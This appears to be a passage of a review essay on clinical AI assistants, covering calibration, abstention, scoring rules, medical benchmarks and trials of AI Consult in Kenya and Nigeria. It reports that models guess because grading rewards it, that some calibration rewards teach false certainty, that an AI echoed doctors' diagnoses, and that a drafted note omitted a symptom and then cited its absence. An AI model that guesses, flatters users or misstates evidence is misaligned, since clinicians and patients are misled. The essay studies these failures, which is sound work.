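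When a confident forecast of no recovery leads doctors to withdraw life support, the self-fulfilling prophecy makes g equal 1 every time, so each death increases the doctors' trust in the assistant, whatever its real accuracy. Developers therefore can't rely on experience to teach doctors to correct such forecasts when they are badly calibrated. Doctors have a better chance of learning to correct forecasts whose outcomes they observe, such as the risk of death among patients who have an operation, though they may need many cases.

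### Words, ranges and reasons for doubt

Bondi and colleagues cite a finding by Bhatt and colleagues that people can misinterpret numerical estimates of uncertainty, and suggest that simple categories may be easier for people without statistical training. Verbal hedges are familiar, but "surgery will probably help" could mean a probability of 55% or 95%. An assistant that uses such words should define them and always use them for the same range of probabilities.

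A range can show uncertainty that a single estimate hides. In the earlier example, a patient has a 55% to 75% chance of survival with surgery and a 40% to 60% chance without it. The midpoints, 65% and 50%, make surgery look clearly better, but the ranges overlap, so surgery could be slightly worse. However, a clinician cannot tell from a range whether it is wide because there were few similar patients or because past surgeons had unrecorded reasons for their choices.

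The message in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gave no reason for the AI's doubt, although different reasons call for different responses:

- If the X-ray is blurred, the clinician can repeat it.
- If the records contain few similar patients, the clinician can consult a specialist who has treated some.
- If past surgeons may have relied on signs that they did not record, the clinician can examine the patient for them.

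Clinicians might be less likely to mistake abstention for a negative result if the AI says why it is abstaining. A clinician could read "the model defers to you" as "pneumonia is unlikely". "I cannot assess pneumonia because the X-ray is blurred" is harder to misread that way. This argument rests only on how the messages read, and an experiment would have to compare the two wordings to confirm it. Explanations of recommendations have often failed to help clinicians reject bad advice, so explanations of doubt might not help either.

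### Asking the clinician to answer first

Another way to protect a clinician's judgement is to ask for a decision before showing the AI's advice. One concern is that people will then defend their first answer and ignore good advice, but Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found that doctors were willing to change their minds. (This is a different trial from the one of diagnostic reasoning by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews.)

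Fifty American doctors watched a video of an actor describing symptoms of possible heart disease, then answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they either read advice from GPT-4 or could ask it questions. They could then change their answer. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

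The trial used one case and had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the gain could have come from reconsidering the answers. The advice was usually good, but when the researchers entered the same prompts into a later version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended a stress test within a few days when the correct answer was to send the patient to the emergency department. Doctors who readily revise their decisions could have followed that wrong advice too.

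In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors either to see an AI's analysis of diagnostic cases before answering or to answer first and then see it. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to form its own opinion, compare it with the doctor's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed.

Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered after them, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). Doctors in the second group had scored 75% with their initial answers. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first group scored 8.9 points higher than the second.

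The trial does not show that clinicians should see advice first when a mistake would be irreversible. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the doctors' initial score, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the trial cannot show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes first, as an earlier radiology study had found.

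Answering first also leaves a record of what the doctor would have done without the AI. Among doctors who answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Nobody can make the same count for doctors who saw the AI first, because their unaided answer is unknown, as is how the patient would have fared without the advice.

This record is useful even when nobody knows the correct treatment. A hospital could see how many surgeons switched from saving a leg to amputating after reading the advice, and how many switched the other way. It could then ask other surgeons to review those cases before the operation.

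The AI also has to form its opinion independently. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but it often did not. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

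An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas can look like a second opinion while adding little. This could be especially misleading when no test can settle the matter, because agreement may be the only reassurance available. A simple remedy is for the software to save the AI's answer before the AI receives the doctor's.

### A physician who approves the AI's draft

Some systems give the AI more of the work but require a physician to approve the result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system, Google's g-AMIE. It questions patients by text message but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician can edit both, and must either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

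Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. An early-career physician and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant also worked through each scenario under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing whether an AI or a person had written them.

The AI gave no individual medical advice in 90% of consultations, compared with 72% for the early-career physicians and 92% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. An automated assessment rated its leading diagnosis correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the physicians and 63% for the other group. These comparisons probably understate what the clinicians can do, because they worked under unfamiliar restrictions without special training.

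Physician review did not reliably improve the AI's drafts. Independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits made the diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. When the draft came from an early-career physician, edits improved the diagnoses in 12. Vedadi and colleagues point out that good drafts have less room to improve, and that the reviewers and judges may have had different ideas of what a note was for. The reviewers did correct some invented details and add urgent referrals that the AI had left out.

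The reviewers approved the AI's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios, sometimes after editing it. The AI's leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 scenarios, so reviewers approved a message in at least 7 of those, although they may have corrected the error in some. The experiment included no deliberately dangerous drafts, so it cannot show how often reviewers would stop one.

Reviewing a draft took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study. Part of the saving comes from not speaking to the patient, which also limits what the physician can add. In one scenario, the AI's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A reviewer could find that mistake by reading the full transcript, but could not find a symptom the AI had never asked about.

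A surgeon who approves an amputation from a transcript cannot feel whether the foot is warm, so the surgeon adds expertise but no new observations. For an irreversible decision, the approving physician should examine the patient and record a plan before opening the AI's draft, even though this would take much of the time the system saves.

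## Training and testing models to state doubt and abstain

The assistant in the day-four example called the prognosis uncertain and pointed out the missing test. A language model will do this reliably only if its training rewards such replies. Training scores the model's answers against a target and adjusts the model to give high-scoring answers more often. When developers have no record of which choice was right, as when a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, they need a substitute for the right answer.

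### Four substitutes for the right answer

In a hypothetical group of 100 cardiac arrest patients whose records look alike, doctors withdraw life support from 60, and all 60 die. Of the other 40, 10 recover.

A model trained on recorded outcomes forecasts a 10% chance of recovery because 10 in 100 such patients recovered. But a doctor deciding whether to continue life support needs to know how many would recover with it. If the 60 patients whose life support was withdrawn had the same prospects as the 40 whose life support continued, the answer is 25%. If doctors chose the 60 because they looked worse, it is probably lower. The answer could be as high as 70% if all of the 60 could have recovered, and it would be 10% if none could have, so the model's forecast is the lowest figure compatible with the records.

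The studies of real patients only partly narrow this gap. The figure for all 100 would be about 21% if Lagebrant and colleagues' estimate held for the 60, and little more than 10% if the median estimate from Elmer and colleagues' experts did.

Developers can instead reward agreement with clinicians, but this trains the model to recommend the most common practice for every patient. Doctors withdrew life support from 60 of these 100 patients, so a model that always recommends withdrawal agrees with them most often. It would also recommend withdrawal for the 10 patients who recovered because their doctors did something else.

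A third possibility is for physicians to write grading criteria. For the day-four question, a reply might earn points for calling the prognosis uncertain and suggesting the missing test, and lose points for saying there is no hope. These criteria can teach a model to include the right elements, but a reply that gives a 10% chance of recovery could earn as many points as one that gives 25%. Physicians could add a criterion for the probability, but they would have to base it on the same incomplete records or on their own experience, which has the same gaps.

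The fourth target is evidence from guidelines and trials. For ordinary treatments, randomised trials make it the best of the four, although using it means treating each patient as an average member of the trial population. No such trial exists for life support, since researchers cannot ethically choose at random who loses it. Guidelines on coma rely on observational studies, and in many of these studies, doctors withdrew treatment from patients with signs of a poor prognosis.

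### The Brier score

A forecast of 10% is neither right nor wrong for a single patient, so developers need a way to score probabilities. The Brier score is

(q − a)²

where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast of recovery scores 0.01 if the patient recovers and 0.81 if the patient dies.

Suppose a share p of patients recover and the model states q for all of them. Its average score is

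p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true share. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Here are the average scores for several forecasts about the 100 patients.

| Stated chance of recovery | Scored on all 100 | Scored on the 40 who kept life support |
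|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 10% | **0.090** | 0.210 |
| 25% | 0.113 | **0.188** |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A model scored on all the records does best by forecasting 10%, and one scored on the 40 does best by forecasting 25%. Both forecasts are honest, but the first is the chance of recovery under the doctors' current habits, and the second is the chance among patients whose treatment continued.

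The first model's best score is lower, at 0.090 compared with 0.188, mainly because deaths after withdrawal are easy to predict. A developer who compared only the best scores would miss this and prefer the first model.

### Why models guess

Language models usually train on questions that have a right answer, and many of these are scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rewards guessing. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by answering and nothing by saying "I don't know". Under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

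A review of ten widely used tests of language models found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer with invented details. If a developer adds one test of honesty to these, a model that guesses when unsure will still score higher on most of the others than one that abstains.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. A model that is 85% sure gains 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses half a point on average and should abstain. This is Chow's rule in different units, with a deferral penalty of 0.2. Because the threshold is part of the question, evaluators can vary it and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty for mistakes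 rises.

Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty for a mistake to the harm it does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. It is more practical for a hospital with one application in mind. If the hospital wants advice on amputation only when the model is at least 98% sure, the model should lose 49 points for a wrong answer.

### Rewards for honest confidence

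Developers can also train a model to state how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and rewarded it with

a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards being right, and the second subtracts the Brier score. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. If that chance is 60%, honesty earns 0.36 and a claim of certainty earns 0.20.

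Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises confident mistakes without limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average, even with honest confidence. The model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table shows this gap in percentage points for similar questions and for six other question sets.

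| | Accuracy, similar questions | Gap | Accuracy, other questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the gap on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the gap was still 21 points, about half its size before training. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model trained to be calibrated on exam questions will be calibrated on its own patients.

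Researchers have trained medical models with rewards that depend on the model's confidence. *CARE* (2026) adds a calibration reward to training on questions about medical images, so that higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for an incorrect one. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats confidence as a bet that the answer is right, so higher confidence brings a larger gain if the answer is right and a larger loss if it is wrong.

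*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some newer rewards lack the guarantee of a proper score. One of them penalises the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. In a simpler version, the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time would then have an average penalty of 0.42 if it always said 70% but 0.30 if it always said 100%, so it would learn to claim certainty.

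All of these methods require known correct answers. Suppose developers ask a model whether each of the 100 coma patients will recover, and grade it against the records. "No" is right 90% of the time, so the model learns to answer "no" with 90% confidence. The training has worked as designed. The model is perfectly calibrated on the records, and it answers because its confidence is above the 80% threshold. But if the true chance of recovery with continued life support is 25%, "no" is right only 75% of the time, so the model should have abstained, and training has removed doubt that the doctor needed to hear.

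### What a model can be unsure about

A model may be unsure of a medical fact that someone can look up, such as whether two drugs interact. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are especially prone to make up answers about facts that appear only once in their training text, if no pattern links those facts to others. Details of very rare diseases might be an example.

A model may also be unsure about the patient because nobody has done the relevant test or mentioned a symptom. The remedy is to ask, examine or wait.

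Doubt about what the other treatment would have done can remain even when the model has every published fact and all the patient's test results. Evaluations of language models mostly cover doubt caused by missing facts or missing test results, because their designers can remove a fact and know what is missing.

### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, combines 20 sets of questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some leave out necessary information and some rest on a false premise. Among 20 leading models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, including in mathematics and science, which that training focuses on.

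*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, although they often failed to abstain. If models can detect an unsolvable problem but still answer it, the fault lies partly in what training rewards, which developers can change. Both studies date from 2025, so their error rates may not apply to current models.

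Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a medical test called MedAbstain. They took multiple-choice questions from a set based on American licensing exams and from a commercial set on clinical reasoning, and made four versions of each:

- the original question
- the original with an added option to abstain
- the question with key facts removed
- the question with key facts removed and an option to abstain

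They also measured doubt without relying on the model's statements about itself. For each question, they built a set of answers from the probabilities the model gave to the options. The method makes such sets include the right answer at least 90% of the time. A set with one answer indicates confidence, and a larger set indicates doubt.

Accurate models often failed to abstain when they were unsure. Adding the option to abstain increased doubt and abstention far more than removing facts did. Larger models, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made little difference. Models abstained most often when facts were missing and the option was available, as they should. But if a model's doubt depends more on the answer options than on the evidence, it is a poor guide to when a doctor should order another test.

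The 90% guarantee depends on questions with known answers. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of each question set to decide how large the answer sets had to be, and tested the models on the rest. A hospital cannot do this for the 60 patients who died after withdrawal, because it has no known answers for them. It could use the other 40 patients, but the guarantee would then hold only for patients like them.

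Models trained on similar records can all make the same mistake, so agreement among them doesn't prove that an answer is correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes basing the decision to abstain on how the models reached agreement. It also describes an earlier system, MediQ, that asks follow-up questions when information is missing. Asking is more useful than abstaining when the doubt concerns the patient, because the doctor may have the answer.

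### HealthBench and physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench tests longer answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations and the grading criteria that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop. Another language model applies these criteria, some of which cover hedging, seeking context and referring emergencies. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that OpenAI wants its models to explain uncertainty without overstating their confidence.

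A newer version, HealthBench Professional, uses tasks from clinicians' work. About a third of its examples come from physicians trying to expose weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (The Decoder) reported that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100, while a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0.

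OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives these scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI built the test and ran the Claude models itself. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company later revised Astra's HealthBench results in the card to correct a misconfiguration, so the launch figure may also be slightly off.

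These totals combine accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities, so a model could gain several points without getting better at expressing doubt. Models have little room left to improve on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians endorsed. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 94.7 on it but 22.9 on the hardest conversations, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

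Long answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, so on HealthBench Professional OpenAI now deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This reduces the benefit of padding, such as adding a stock sentence about uncertainty to every reply, but it does not measure whether the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

Physicians also disagree about the grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a reply met a criterion. Physicians grading the same reply on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was lowest for hedging, at 19.2%, and highest for seeking context, at 30.0%.

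The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when there was no uncertainty, but no higher when the medicine itself was unsettled. Test designers could therefore reduce some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. The result for unsettled medicine is encouraging for training, since physicians can apparently agree on whether a reply handles an open medical question acceptably. But they can also agree that a hedge is well worded when the probability behind it is wrong.

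### Harm from leaving things out

A model that learns to be cautious may leave out something the patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured such omissions using 100 cases based on real written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each case also had ten variants, with changes that should not affect the advice. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions in total. Recommending a harmful action counts as an error of commission, and leaving out a beneficial one counts as an error of omission.

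One patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting the oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed doubt, warning that another reaction could be worse, but still recommended the dangerous step. It called a cautious second attempt reasonable and planned extra medication and monitoring.

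Twenty language models and four clinical AI tools made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that in an earlier version of the study, larger models and models with better reasoning scored higher on restraint but not on safety or completeness.

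The omission figures need some care because the grading program often counted an action as missing if the reply implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Specialists, mostly at academic hospitals, estimated the harm, and nobody observed it in patients. Wu and colleagues say the rates should not be read as rates of injury in real clinics.

The test also has no good way to score abstention. A model that declined every case would score much like the "do nothing" comparison, although a doctor who got no advice would still treat the patient. The harm rate also leaves out actions with an average rating near the middle of the scale, where benefit and harm seemed balanced, so neither recommending nor omitting them counts as harmful. A statement of doubt would be most useful for these actions.

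Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 to practising physicians in a randomised study with 101 participants. Access to the model improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested.

*IatroBench* (2026) also looked for harmful omissions in six models, using a preregistered analysis. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 for Claude Opus to 2.28 for Llama 4 Maverick, where 0 means no harm. Average commission harm, which comes from dangerous recommendations, was below 0.5 for four models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 0.09, so a developer who tested only for commission harm would have ranked it first, despite its omission harm of 1.13. Opus scored the answers, including its own, so its first place for omissions is less certain than the general pattern.

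How far such automatic graders can be trusted depends on what they judge. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Nasser that language models asked for absolute scores showed almost no agreement with one another (0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The graders in Wu and colleagues' study agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed among themselves, at around 0.8 on a similar scale. Their task was easier because they checked whether a reply contained particular actions that physicians had already rated.

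### When the doctor suggests a wrong answer

A model may state its doubt properly and then drop it when a doctor disagrees. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports progress in reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but the claim is about the model in general, not medical advice. MedAbstain and NOHARM each test only a single reply, so they cannot show whether a model would stick to it when challenged. The best evidence so far is indirect. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was far more likely to list all three of a doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them first.

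Researchers could test this without knowing the right treatment. They could ask for a forecast on the day-four patient, then ask again with the doctor's remark "I think there is no hope" added, and a third time with an optimistic remark instead. Any difference between the forecasts would come from the doctor's opinion. Some difference could be reasonable, because the doctor may have seen something missing from the record. A good assistant would ask what the doctor saw, and keep its forecast from the record separate from the doctor's view.

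### Testing doubt about an effect nobody can observe

Nobody can grade a forecast for one of the 60 patients, but a question about what the records can show has a correct answer. Researchers could give a model the figures for the 100 patients and ask what percentage would have recovered if doctors had continued life support for all of them. The records alone are consistent with any answer from 10% to 70%. An answer of 25% is acceptable only if the model states its assumption that doctors' choices were unrelated to prognosis, and an answer of 10% only if it states its assumption that none of the 60 could have recovered. A grader can check whether the model states these assumptions, so developers could also use such questions in training.

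In a harder version, researchers would generate both outcomes for each simulated patient and show the model only one. They could count how often the model's range for a group of patients contains the group's true recovery rate, and check whether the model abstains when the range is too wide to support a recommendation. A model that always answered "0% to 100%" would never be wrong, so the score would also have to penalise needlessly wide ranges.

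Success on simulated patients would show that the model can reason correctly from stated assumptions, but not which assumptions hold in a particular hospital. If the simulated doctors relied only slightly on unrecorded signs and the real ones relied on them heavily, the model's ranges would be too narrow, however well it had done on the test.

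## Randomised trials in working clinics

Trials in working clinics can test whether patients do better when their clinicians use an assistant. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who was treating him, thought he had a cold. AI Consult, an AI clinical assistant, flagged his fast heart rate and advised her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

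Someone could check this advice, as with most diagnoses. Njeri says she would have missed the defect. She is probably right, but nobody can know whether another clinician would have found it a month later, or how much the delay would have harmed the boy.

A randomised trial doesn't answer that question for any one patient. It gives the assistant to some clinicians, chosen at random, and compares how their patients fare with how other clinicians' patients fare. If the assistant changes the care of a share s of patients, and the change improves their results by d on average, the trial measures

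s × d

Suppose an assistant changes the treatment of one patient in ten. Among those patients, it prevents a bad outcome for 6% and causes one for 4%. Their average benefit is 2 percentage points, so a trial of all patients would show a benefit of 0.2 points. The trial cannot show which patients' treatment changed, because nobody sees what the same clinician would have done without the assistant.

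### Better notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but can leave their decision unchanged.

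*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to about half of the officers in each clinic, chosen at random. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

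The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write down missing details, so a note can improve without any change in the patient's care. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, and these are the errors that fuller notes would reduce most. Two physicians who rated the same note also agreed only weakly on whether it contained a treatment error (0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, but a shared preference for thorough notes could create a false one.

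Penda also phoned patients after eight days, but only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Officers at first left many red alerts unresolved. Penda responded by coaching them and showing each officer how their share of visits with unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. That share fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the other group, for whom the tool ran silently. Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, so they were learning either better habits or how to avoid alerts.

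Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an officer may leave an alert red on purpose. Penda's measure counts a justified override the same as an unread warning. Ranking officers by this measure pressures them to accept advice they should reject.

### The trial of treatment failure

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients at Penda's clinics did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 52 officers to use it and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who used the assistant with one patient could apply what they learned to the next patient, even without the assistant.

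Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A visit counted as a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
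| Patients analysed | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failures | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 17 | 14 |

The raw odds ratio for treatment failure was 1.08, which slightly favours working without the AI. After adjustment for clinic and officer, it was 0.77, which favours the AI, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, the value for no effect.

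Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the likeliest reason is that the two groups came from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the AI group would have more of them even if the AI helped. These invented figures for two clinics show how:

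| | With AI | Failed | Without AI | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 1,100 | 33 (3.0%) | 400 | 16 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 100 | 1 (1.0%) | 600 | 9 (1.5%) |
| **Both** | 1,200 | 34 (2.8%) | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with the AI in each clinic but worse when the clinics are combined. The surgical records were misleading for the same reason, although the imbalance here arose by chance rather than from doctors' choices. Random assignment evens out such differences when many units are assigned, but this trial assigned only 103 officers, even though it had thousands of patients.

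The adjusted analysis is fairer because it mostly compares patients within the same clinic. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, which fits this explanation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. NPR reported it as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That description does not show that the AI group had more failures.

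The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2.0% to 1.8% in the example of the assistant that changes one treatment in ten, they would have needed about 73,000 patients in each group, and more to allow for similarities among one officer's patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment. Even much better decisions would therefore change few outcomes. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, so a benefit too small for this trial to detect could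 still be worth having.

The notes improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the AI. But the team found no clear differences in the specific practices they checked, such as antibiotics for fever and treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these checks covered very few patients (59 received a malaria drug), so they could easily have missed a real improvement. The trial does not show whether the AI improved care that most patients did not need or mainly improved what officers wrote.

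(Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical guidance for building the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues report that it had no role in the trial itself.)

### How well officers filtered the advice

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified.

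In most of the unjustified cases, officers had followed the advice at least partly. They rejected only 232 pieces of advice altogether, so even if every rejection was unjustified, they followed at least some of the advice in the other 484 unjustified cases. They followed it fully in at most 195 of those, so they followed it only in part in at least 289. The reviewers apparently often objected when an officer took only some of what was mostly good advice.

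They were also judging from records. An officer may skip a recommended test because the patient cannot pay for it or had it last week, and may not record the reason. Some decisions that look unjustified in the records could therefore have been reasonable.

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer pressed a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had used it. The advice included something potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) the officer's final notes included at least part of the harmful advice. Officers used the AI's advice to reduce a risk in their original notes in 118 visits, which the researchers put at 22% of the cases where it offered such help. They conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice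 than on beneficial advice.

Inertia could explain much of this gap, which would otherwise suggest automation bias of a worse kind than most laboratory experiments have found. The researchers looked again at the 37 visits with the most serious concerns. In most of them, the AI had failed to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who then changed nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas an officer could benefit from good advice only by changing the plan. Officers changed nothing in 62% of all visits.

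The serious cases point to a different danger, that the assistant will agree with a mistake. A surgeon about to amputate a leg that could recover has less reason to reconsider if the assistant approves the plan.

### Doctors who examined the same patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a way to compare advice with the patient as well as with the notes. They worked in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers who had three years of training. Each of 660 patients went through the same steps:

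1. A health worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A large language model commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a second version.
3. A doctor at the clinic examined the patient independently, then chose and gave the treatment.
4. Researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The doctor rated both of the worker's plans without knowing which one came after the AI's comments.

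Nobody treated a patient on the AI's advice, so bad advice could not hurt anyone. Each patient also supplied a plan from before and a plan from after, so the two sets of plans could not differ because of who the patients were, as the two groups at Penda did. (A software error meant that doctors in the first weeks always saw the original plan first. The ratings therefore come from the 491 patients enrolled after the team fixed it.)

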